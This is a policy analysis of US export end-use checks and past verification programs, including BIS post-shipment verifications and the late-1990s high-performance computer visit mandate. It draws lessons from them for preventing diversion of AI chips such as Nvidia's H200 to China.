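# What Past End-Use Verification Programs Reveal About Preventing AI Chip Diversion

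## How end-use checks work and why AI chips are controlled

Governments restrict the export of weapons, and of civilian goods with military uses, mainly through licenses. To get a license, a company tells its government who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods. The license records the declared use, but it cannot show whether the buyer keeps to it once the goods have left the country. Governments usually address this with end-use checks, in which officials find out, normally by visiting, whether the buyer is genuine and uses the goods as declared.

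The United States runs three such programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, checks exports of civilian goods with military uses, including AI chips. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers weapons that American companies sell abroad. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government transfers to other governments.

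### An imagined sale to Malaysia

Suppose an American manufacturer, the exporter, sells 100 AI servers with eight chips each to a data center company in Johor, Malaysia. The data center company is the end user, meaning it will run the machines. The servers ship through a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges shipping) in Singapore, a transshipment hub, meaning a trading center that goods pass through on their way to another country.

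After that, the forwarder could ship the crates to Shenzhen. The data center company could take delivery and quietly resell half the servers to another firm nearby. It could also keep all 100 and rent out their computing power to a customer barred by American rules. Each would be diversion, the transfer of goods to a user, place or purpose that the export rules do not allow.

BIS can check the end use of an export before or after it ships. In a pre-license check, an official visits Johor before any server ships to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use what it has ordered. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery and tries to find the servers. Pre-license checks apply only to sales that need a license, but BIS can make a post-shipment verification whether or not the exporter needed one, according to *U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide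 for companies that trade with China.

### The five steps of a check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus, divides the process into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

In targeting, an export compliance specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky sales, guided by an annual BIS strategy, and submits the proposed checks for approval. The Johor sale might stand out if the buyer had registered as a company only after October 2022, when the US began to restrict AI chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises exporters to check the buyer's registration date too, along with whether the data center has the power, cooling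 and floor space for the machines.

To schedule a visit, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and whoever will make the visit settles the details with the US embassy and the host government. The buyer may well know about the visit in advance.

An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, usually makes the visit. BIS keeps these officers in seven overseas locations, according to the Commerce Department. It can also send a special agent or what it calls a sentinel team. On site, the officer tries to account for the goods, looks at how the buyer uses them and collects evidence, then writes a trip report with a recommended rating.

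After the check, the specialist has five days to document it by entering the result and a recommended rating in BIS's case system. A supervisor then reviews the file and makes the final decision. This division of labor matters because the person who rates the Johor data center will probably never have seen it and can judge only from what the officer wrote down.

BIS has three ratings to choose from:

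- Favorable: the officer found nothing wrong. The official definition is stronger ("full compliance" with the license terms and export rules), but a visit can hardly establish that much.
- Unfavorable: there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check.

The unverified rating covers very different situations. The inspector general lists a buyer who will not cooperate, a site the officer is not allowed to enter, a business the officer cannot find, and goods the officer cannot account for. A smuggler's front company would get this rating, and so might an honest firm that had moved offices or whose government refused the visit.

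The rating determines what the specialist does in the reporting step. A favorable result needs no further action. After an unfavorable one, the specialist puts the parties on the Watch List, BIS's internal list for closer screening, and opens an investigative lead. After an unverified one, the specialist adds them to the Watch List and nominates them for the Unverified List, a public list of buyers BIS could not verify. The Entity List is the most severe of the three lists. Exporters need a license to send its members the American goods covered by their listing. The Commerce Department warns that a company can also be added to the Entity List if BIS cannot verify its reliability or cannot carry out the check.

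### Finding rate and detection rate

Almost every published figure about end-use checks describes what happened during the checks. These figures don't measure how much diversion the program catches, which is what a program designer wants to know.

Suppose exporters ship 2,000 shipments of servers in a year and buyers divert 50 of them. BIS checks 100 shipments and finds a problem in 10. The coverage rate, the share of shipments that receive a check, is 5 percent. The finding rate, the share of completed checks that turn up a problem, is 10 percent. The detection rate, the share of all diversions that the program discovers, is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent.

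Now let buyers divert 500 lots, and leave everything that BIS does and sees unchanged. Coverage is still 5 percent and the finding rate is still 10 percent, but the detection rate has dropped to 2 percent. Nothing in BIS's own files would reveal the change. In symbols:

detection rate = finding rate × (number of checks ÷ number of diversions)

Nobody has the last number. Smugglers do not report it, and a program's own checks give a fair estimate of it only if officials choose some of the checks at random and inspectors rarely miss anything.

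A finding rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A low rate could mean that buyers are honest, perhaps because they fear a visit, but it could equally mean that BIS visits the wrong buyers or that buyers hide violations well. According to the inspector general, officers made 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS recorded as mainly related to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, meaning the check was not completed. The finding rate is 6.5 percent (38 of 582) if unverified checks are excluded and 19.5 percent if they are counted as problems. With unverified checks excluded, the rate rose from 1.4 percent in 2022 to 8.2 percent in 2023. Evasion may have grown, or BIS may have become better at choosing whom to visit, but we cannot tell which from the ratings.

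### What an AI chip is, and why the US restricts it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. It performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of a model's computation. Nvidia's H200 is the most important example for current policy. Buyers usually receive these chips inside servers, so the rules cover both the servers and the bare chips.

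The rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The US has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022. BIS gave military reasons at the time and repeats them in its 2025 guidance, which says China uses the chips to speed up military decisions and planning, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The Commerce Department also says that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the line between the army, private companies and universities, so an American exporter may be unable to tell which Chinese buyers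 have military links. A promise of civilian use is worth little if officials cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, and this is probably a large part of the reason the US restricted sales to the whole country.

When the US restricts exports to one country, buyers can get chips through others, and BIS has been closing those routes ever since. In November 2023 it began requiring a license for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were located. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses almost worldwide, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS feared the rule would hold back American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries.

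### The rules in December 2026

What an exporter must do now depends on who the buyer is, where the buyer is, and who will use the computing power.

| Buyer | Rule for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Company in China or Macau, chips up to about H200 level | License; BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions |
| Company in China or Macau, stronger chips | License; BIS presumes denial |
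| Company elsewhere abroad with a Chinese parent | License; BIS presumes denial |
| Other non-American company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | License, since November 19, 2026 |
| American-owned company in those five countries | No license, but reporting requirements |
| Government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there | No license, since July 10, 2026 |
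| Data center anywhere that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with a Chinese parent | License; BIS decides case by case |

Similar restrictions apply to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and to companies based there.

The first row dates from January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls below both limits. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the US. An independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as described. The buyer must have security procedures and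 screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. The next day, President Trump added a 25 percent tariff, which Morrison Foerster says applies when the chips enter the US on their way abroad.

The laboratory test establishes what the chip is before it leaves the US. After that, the policy depends on the buyer's procedures and the exporter's certificate, which brings back the reliance on promises that the 2022 restrictions had largely removed. BIS writes that it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it does not commit to a number of visits.

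It is hard to establish how many chips this concerns. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also controls these sales through import licenses. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, and adds that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Two days before that report, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*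 (2026) reported that Nvidia itself had halted sales. A coverage rate for these sales would differ greatly depending on whether it was calculated from chips approved or chips delivered.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, that it had not. If the Johor company belonged to a Beijing firm, its servers would have needed a license all along. BIS did allow genuine data centers to keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

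BIS (2026) loosened the rules in the Gulf in July, giving the Emirati government and approved companies license-free access under a May 2025 cooperation agreement. Without a license there is no pre-license check, so any check on those buyers has to come after delivery.

The largest recent change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since November 19 while the agency takes comments. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and added the license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Before November 19, a Malaysian-owned buyer in Johor planning no prohibited use could have received its 100 servers without a license.

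The same rule also covers computing that customers rent over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H200s) to companies with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centers count as one, and that the requirement also applies when a data center changes its customers after delivery. Data centers that already provide such a service have 90 days, until mid-February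 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, are exempt.

If the Johor company's 800 chips are H200s, renting all of them to a Chinese firm would put it over the threshold, but renting out 700 would not. An inspector walking past the racks would see the same 100 servers in both cases.

### Where, who and what for

A verifier can ask where the chips are, who holds them and what they are used for, but a good answer to one of these questions provides little information about the other two.

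Location is the most physical of the three, since an officer in Johor can look for the servers and compare their serial numbers with the shipping documents. But a Beijing firm could buy the company that owns the servers without moving them. The location would still match the declaration even though the user had changed. An officer would learn of that change from ownership records and contracts. The owner could also stay the same while a new tenant began training a model on the servers remotely from another country. To find that out, someone would need to know who the data center's customers are, how much computing each one receives and, for the recommender exemption, what kind of software they run.

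## Choosing which shipments to check

An officer can find out where goods are, who holds them, or what the buyer does with them only if BIS has selected that sale for a check. BIS selects very few sales, though the exact share depends on the denominator.

### How few exports BIS checks

The highest published coverage rate is about 6 percent of licenses, based on *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers post-shipment verifications in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia. The Commerce Department approved 7,680 licenses for exports to those countries and completed 428 verifications. The rate is approximate because some of the verifications were for goods that had not needed a license.

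The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reports a far lower rate. It compares post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong with all American exports to the two places.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong (millions) | Coverage rate (share of all exports) |
|---|---|---|---|
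| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 0.0054% |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 0.0041% |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 0.0031% |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 0.0125% |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 0.0097% |
| Total | 642 | 9.35 | 0.0069% |

The auditors correctly describe this as "less than 1 percent", but even in the best year the rate was only one-eightieth of 1 percent. The 642 also includes 23 checks that BIS approved but never carried out.

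The 6 percent and the 0.007 percent differ by a factor of about 800, almost entirely because the first is a share of licenses and the second is a share of exports of every kind. The amount of checking was similar in the two periods. The Commerce Department completed about 143 verifications a year across eight countries of concern in the earlier period, and BIS approved about 128 a year for China and Hong Kong alone in the later one.

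Most of those 9.35 million exports were not sensitive. In its reply to an earlier audit, BIS said that the vast majority of American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that some, such as farm products, carry too little risk to justify a visit. The most useful denominator would be the number of exports that a smuggler might want, but the public version of the June audit does not include that count.

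In fiscal 2013, BIS processed 24,782 license applications and completed 1,033 end-use checks of both kinds, or 4.2 checks per 100 applications, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020). By fiscal 2017, it had 34,142 applications and 1,089 checks, or 3.2 per 100. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June gives more recent figures of over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024 and over 45,000 applications in 2024, or about 3 per 100. These ratios measure workload more than coverage, since BIS also checks goods that didn't need an export license.

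### What a random check would catch

Suppose that BIS had drawn its 174 checks for fiscal 2024 at random from the 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong, and that a smuggler had sent 100 of those exports. The chance that at least one check would hit one of the smuggler's shipments is

1 − (1 − 174 ÷ 1,786,369)^100 ≈ 0.0097

or about 1 percent. For the chance to reach 50 percent, BIS would have to select each of the smuggler's shipments with a probability of about 0.7 percent, which is some 70 times the random rate. In other words, its targeting would have to be about 70 times better than chance.

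This calculation assumes that BIS carries out all 174 checks, that it selects each shipment independently, and that the smuggler's goods appear in export records as going to China or Hong Kong. It also assumes that officers recognize every diversion they visit. If they recognize only half, targeting has to be about 140 times better than chance. The smuggler can also send the same goods in 10 large shipments instead of 100 small ones. The chance that random checks include one of those shipments then falls to 0.1 percent, and targeting has to be about 690 times better than chance.

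Part of the seventyfold improvement over chance is easy to achieve. If only 25,000 of the 1.79 million exports were goods that a smuggler would want, BIS could reach even odds by drawing its 174 checks at random from those 25,000. Any further improvement would have to come from telling suspicious sales from honest ones, which is the hard part of a specialist's job.

### How specialists pick their targets

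For its May 2026 audit of Russia-related checks, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight export compliance specialists who had selected them. BIS requires specialists to apply the criteria in its annual targeting strategy, but most of the eight did not know about the strategy or did not use it. (The auditors' wording varies: they also write, more weakly, that most specialists did not indicate whether they used it.)

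The specialists also searched different periods. One looked at transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Searching further back can reveal a pattern in a buyer's orders, but goods that left five years ago are hard to trace, and five years is also the general time limit for bringing an export case. None of the eight carried out a risk assessment, a systematic comparison of where in their region diversion was most likely. They also kept no records of the analysis behind their selections, so BIS can't determine which selection methods led to good checks.

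Most of the searching was manual. Specialists ran queries on millions of shipping records, compared data from separate systems and kept track of candidates in spreadsheets. BIS's case system began as a tool for tracking investigations and cannot merge data sources, suggest candidates or import a shipment record. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain databases, so they worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had pulled for them. Specialists learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 restrictions on AI chips, by email. Supervisors approved the selections, but when the auditors asked what they reviewed, they described checking the data for accuracy and did not mention the targeting criteria.

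The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had told BIS much of this in its 2020 audit, which covered fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The auditors spoke to six of the seven specialists then in the job and found that they used different methods, with look-back periods from one month to three years. They also compared the reasons specialists had recorded for their checks with five of the official criteria, and found that the two matched no more than 66 percent of the time. BIS agreed to write standard procedures. When the auditors returned, they found guides that explained how to enter data in the case system but gave specialists little help in finding risky shipments.

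The choices may have been good even though the methods were inconsistent. The 2020 auditors accepted that regions differ and that most specialists drew on many years of experience, and someone who knows the freight forwarders in Dubai might well choose better than someone following a written rule. But BIS loses that knowledge when the specialist leaves, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent at the agency.

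The 2020 auditors also ran some searches, which give a rough idea of what software could add. In one, they compared the names on BIS's public lists of restricted buyers with export records and found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS reviewed 40 of these. The addresses differed in 39, and BIS already knew about the other one.

Another search worked much better. The auditors looked for exports that had used a license exception reserved for 44 low-risk countries but were going somewhere else. They found nine. Four were already part of enforcement cases, and three became new investigative leads. They then widened the search to include exports to an eligible country that involved a company tied to an ineligible one. This produced 46 results, of which two were in existing cases and three became new leads. Many of the others had innocent explanations, such as a mistyped country code.

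These numbers are small, and the nine exports were visible only because a software fault let through filings that the system normally blocks. Still, a contradiction inside a shipping record looks like a better clue than a familiar name, because a smuggler can change a company's name in a day, but making the buyer, the route and the declared use consistent takes more work.

### What BIS says about the numbers

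BIS replied to the May audit in a letter dated March 24, 2026, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General printed at the end of its report. BIS objected to comparing end-use checks with total exports, because most exports are outside its authority, carry little risk or have no connection with Russia or Belarus.

BIS also says that the number of checks depends on resources. During the audit period, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in 10 locations. (The figure of seven in the Commerce Department's guide probably predates three posts that BIS opened in 2022.) Two special agents based in the US traveled to countries that no officer covered. BIS points out that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, and takes this as a sign that the checks are effective. The auditors' summary of BIS's letter wrongly describes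 all of these results as unfavorable.

BIS is right about total exports, but its case for not setting a number of checks is weaker. The auditors asked it to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying an "arbitrary number" would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors answered that BIS already sets a yearly target for checks in its performance plan. If BIS cannot say how many checks would be enough, Congress will find it hard to judge how many officers to pay for.

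It would also be a mistake to project the 20 percent figure onto exports that nobody checked, because specialists pick the most suspicious exports for checking. Suppose they pick 200 out of 10,000, and officers visit all 200 and find 40 diversions, a finding rate of 20 percent. Applied to all 10,000 exports, that rate would mean 2,000 diversions. But the other 9,800 might include only 10 diversions, or they might include 400 if careful smugglers have learned to look ordinary, and officers couldn't tell which from the 200 visits.

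BIS could learn more by choosing some of its checks at random, provided it drew them from a narrow pool. If inspectors who never missed a violation checked 174 random exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong and found nothing wrong, BIS could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a diversion rate above 1.7 percent. Up to about 30,000 exports a year could still be diverted. If the 174 checks were drawn instead from a pool of 2,000 AI server shipments, the same result would mean that up to about 30 could still be diverted. The drawback is that most random visits would go to honest buyers, which is hard to defend when officers are scarce.

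### Officers and money

In July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for large increases (*FY27 BIS Budget*).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

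The enforcement figures come from Kessler, and the bureau-wide totals come from Torres (2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The request would continue a steep rise from fiscal 2025, when the enforcement unit had only $87 million (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Peters, who runs the unit, said violators "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods.

It is unclear whether 25 officials are actually working abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* notes that the request would add 40 export control officers there, which suggests that Kessler's 25 are mainly such officers. But in February 2026, Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned Peters, still spoke of "only 11" (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*). The 25 may include posts that Congress has funded but BIS has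 not yet filled. In 2025, BIS hoped to go from 12 officers to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request*.

Congress seems willing to provide most of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarizes a bill that would give BIS $414.2 million. The committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

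More funding has not always led to many more end-use checks. A later GAO review found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Over the same period, end-use checks rose by a little over a third and license applications by about 80 percent. Part of the new money went to an office not involved in end-use checks. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

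If BIS does get 65 officers, and each makes as many visits as each of the 11 did, the number of checks in China and Hong Kong would rise from 174 to about 1,030, assuming the host governments allowed that many. The chance of a random check hitting the smuggler with 100 shipments would rise from 1 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. That would help, but BIS would still have to rely mainly on targeting.

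### Why the arithmetic differs for AI chips

Inspectors could check a large share of AI chip shipments because the chips are few compared with most exports, expensive, and bought in large lots. Reuters reported that the US had approved nearly 900,000 chips for sale to China in six months. If they all shipped, eight to a server and 100 servers to a lot, there would be about 1,125 lots. BIS made about 700 checks worldwide in an average six months of fiscal 2024, so it could visit about 60 percent of those lots if it made no other checks. The checks it now makes in China and Hong Kong, about 87 in six months, would cover nearly 8 percent of the lots, about 800 times its current coverage of all exports there. The lot size is an assumption, and actual deliveries were far smaller than approvals.

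The cost of a visit is easier to justify when the goods are worth more. The 23 checks in China and Hong Kong that BIS never carried out concerned goods worth $1.75 million in total, or about $76,000 per check. A visit that costs $20,000 would come to about a quarter of that average. If an AI server costs $300,000, a lot of 100 is worth $30 million, and the same visit would come to less than 0.1 percent of the lot's value. The server and visit costs are only illustrative, but they would have to be badly wrong to make expense a good reason for leaving a large lot unchecked.

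Large lots also help smugglers, who need to divert fewer of them. BIS has 100 chances to pick a smuggler's shipment if he sends 100 small ones, but only one if he diverts a single large lot. If BIS selected lots at random, it would have to check half of them to have an even chance of checking the diverted one. For the same chance of checking at least one diverted lot, it would have to check 21 percent if the smuggler diverted three lots and 7 percent if he diverted ten. Checking 8 percent of lots would be extraordinary for ordinary exports, but it would probably miss a smuggler who needs only one lot to get 800 chips.

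The pool of lots to check has to include sales to Malaysia, Singapore and similar places, even where the buyer needs no license. Kessler mentioned an indictment over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia, and servers that take such a route may never appear in American records as exports to China. The pool also has to include old sales, because a buyer can resell servers the week after an officer has counted them. For the same reason, a program that reports a coverage rate for AI chips should also report how recent its visits were. If chips stay worth smuggling for four years, the number of lots to watch is about four times the number sold in a year.

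*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) concludes that on-site inspections are effective but so labor-intensive that BIS should reserve them for high-risk exports, and that even $450 million would not fully close the agency's resource gap. This seems right for exported chips as a whole, but less so for those held by the largest buyers. If 200 data centers abroad held most of the exported chips, 65 officers could visit each one several times a year and have time left over, so BIS would need to be selective mainly about smaller buyers.

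## Getting permission to visit the buyer

After BIS selects a sale to check, an officer needs the buyer's consent to visit, and often the consent of the buyer's government, because American officials have no legal power to enter a building in Malaysia or China. The fullest record of what happens when a government withholds consent comes from the late 1990s. Congress had ordered the Commerce Department to visit every high-performance computer that American companies sold to about 50 countries, and to explain each visit it failed to make. Like AI servers, these computers went mostly to civilian buyers but could also help to design weapons.

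### Why Congress ordered the visits

In January 1996, the Clinton administration relaxed its export controls on high-performance computers. Civilian buyers in about 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel, could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a license. Military buyers still needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS, and the exporter had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military. The number of computer licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to a 1998 GAO review.

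Some computers soon reached the wrong buyers. GAO reports that exporters illegally sent 17 of them to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, there were 16 IBM machines at Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The US wanted them back, but after two years of talks it settled for Russia moving them to a new commercial computing center in the same town. In China, a government review reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it without a license. The computer was returned to the US in November 1997.

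The same month, Congress passed a defense act for fiscal 1998 that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before each sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the 50 countries. The department also had to conduct a post-shipment verification of each computer, licensed or not.

The threshold came from the 1996 policy, and GAO found that officials could not explain how they chose it. A Stanford University study for the government had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, but GAO thought the study had little evidence for this.

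### The first year of visits

In the first year, the Commerce Department verified 104 of 390 exported computers, or 27 percent, as GAO reported in September 1999.

| Destination | Computers exported | Verified | Coverage rate (share of computers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
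| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, the department verified 103 of 199 computers. It sent two-person teams on a few trips to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India, and had help from embassy staff. Most of the remaining checks were planned or pending at an embassy.

The 190 failures in China had different causes:

- 105 computers had shipped before June 1998, when China began to allow visits under an arrangement between the two countries' trade ministries. China would not let Americans inspect these machines later either.
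- 82 had shipped after the arrangement but without a Chinese end-user certificate, a document from the Chinese government that the arrangement required for a visit.
- 3 were the subject of requests that were still pending.

China was responsible for the 105, but the United States was largely responsible for the 82. The Commerce Department did not require exporters to get the certificate until January 1999, and then only for computers shipped after February 11. For about eight months, American companies could legally sell China computers that American officials had no way to visit. An AI chip program could avoid this by requiring exporters, from the first day, to get any document needed for a visit before they ship.

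All 104 completed checks were favorable, though a visit could confirm a computer's location much better than what it was calculating. In a check the department had not yet completed, officials found that a distributor had resold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of American rules. Neither computer was among the exports to China.

The finding rate was therefore zero, even though the visits had probably uncovered two diversions. If the department had counted those two computers as completed checks, the rate would have been 2 of 106, or 1.9 percent. Any program that reports only completed checks is likely to have this problem, because an honest buyer's file can be closed quickly while a suspicious one turns into an investigation. A program should publish its open cases, and how long they have been open, next to its finding rate.

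### What the advance-notice rule achieved

The other rule in the act needed no foreign government's permission. When an exporter gave notice of a sale, the Commerce Department passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a license.

Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales, and agencies objected to 101. The Commerce Department then approved 16 licenses, denied 6 and returned 79 applications without action. GAO considered a returned application a blocked export, so the rule stopped 85 sales, about 9 percent of the total, at least for a time. Some exporters sold the buyer a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS instead, and the department had no system for tracking which exporters applied again.

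The contrast is sharpest for China. Agencies could examine all 503 proposed sales involving China and objected to 59, but inspectors saw only one computer. Many of the objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies that the arms control agency believed had close ties to the military.

An objection is weaker evidence than a visit because it shows only that an agency was worried. Nobody knows how many of the 85 computers would have reached a weapons program. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received such computers without a license. The Commerce Department replied that this was only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports, but GAO took the nine as proof that the notices helped identify suspect buyers.

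Who reviews the notices also seems to matter. The arms control agency objected 59 times and the Defense Department 55 times, but the Commerce Department objected only 3 times. Their views may have differed less than these counts suggest, because agencies often stayed silent once another had objected. Still, a program that left the decision to the Commerce Department alone would probably have stopped far fewer sales.

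### How the mandate faded

The Commerce Department told GAO that the visits took staff away from investigations. It also predicted that checking every computer would soon be impossible, because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department could not name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff and had not analyzed when the task would become impossible.

GAO was right about the first year. A program that must visit 390 computers is not large, and more inspectors would have made almost no difference in China, where two-thirds of the missing checks were. The Clinton administration also objected that it was wasteful to visit every site regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already been there. That objection seems better to me than the one about numbers.

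The department's prediction was right for a fixed threshold. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so a limit of 2,000 would have covered ordinary office machines. The law let the president raise the threshold for advance notice, and in October 1999 Congress made any such increase apply to the visits too. The White House could then shrink the mandate by raising the threshold, although it could not take China or Russia off the list of countries, because the law barred the removal of nuclear powers outside NATO.

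The notice threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS in early 2000 and to 12,500 that August. By 2004, BIS wanted exporters to file post-shipment reports only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original threshold. The visits had fallen behind by January 2002, when the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress of a backlog of about 700 checks, some for computers too old to be worth controlling. He also said China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

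Congress never repealed the mandate. The House voted down a repeal 217 to 207 in May 2003, and the text is still in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed in April 2006 (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). Mainly reporting requirements remain in the export regulations. Under the eCFR's *High performance computers* section, exporters must report the serial numbers of the fastest machines they ship to these countries and, for China, the number of the end-user certificate.

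A rule that required a visit to every AI chip above a set performance would become outdated in the same way. Officials would have to raise the threshold regularly, and each increase would be a chance to weaken the program. Congress could limit that risk by setting the threshold relative to the best chips on sale, for example at a quarter of their performance. But older chips would then drop out of the program while they were still useful when used in large numbers.

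### China's terms for visits

China continued to limit the number and scope of visits after 1998. In 2004 the United States and China signed an End Use Visit Understanding, which set procedures and allowed more visits. Its text is classified, but a 2008 GAO report describes its central requirement, a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce about the end user.

Even so, checks remained limited. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licenses for equipment and materials used to make chips in China, 903 of them on the condition that it conduct a post-shipment verification. The department did not let GAO publish how many verifications it conducted, arguing that the figure would help violators.

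In October 2007, China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited Chinese organizations from hosting foreign officials for export control interviews or investigations without its permission. After that, even a Chinese company that wanted to cooperate needed the ministry's approval before it could host an American officer.

### The October 2022 policy

On October 7, 2022, the day it announced the first restrictions on AI chips, BIS began to penalize buyers whose governments blocked checks. According to WTTL (2022), a trade newsletter, BIS puts a buyer on the Unverified List if the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it. If the government still does not cooperate, BIS starts a second 60-day process that can end with the buyer on the Entity List.

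A buyer on the Unverified List can no longer receive goods under license exceptions, and it must sign a statement before it receives goods that need no license. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a possible legal ground for then adding the buyer to the Entity List. A committee of several departments decides on these additions by majority vote.

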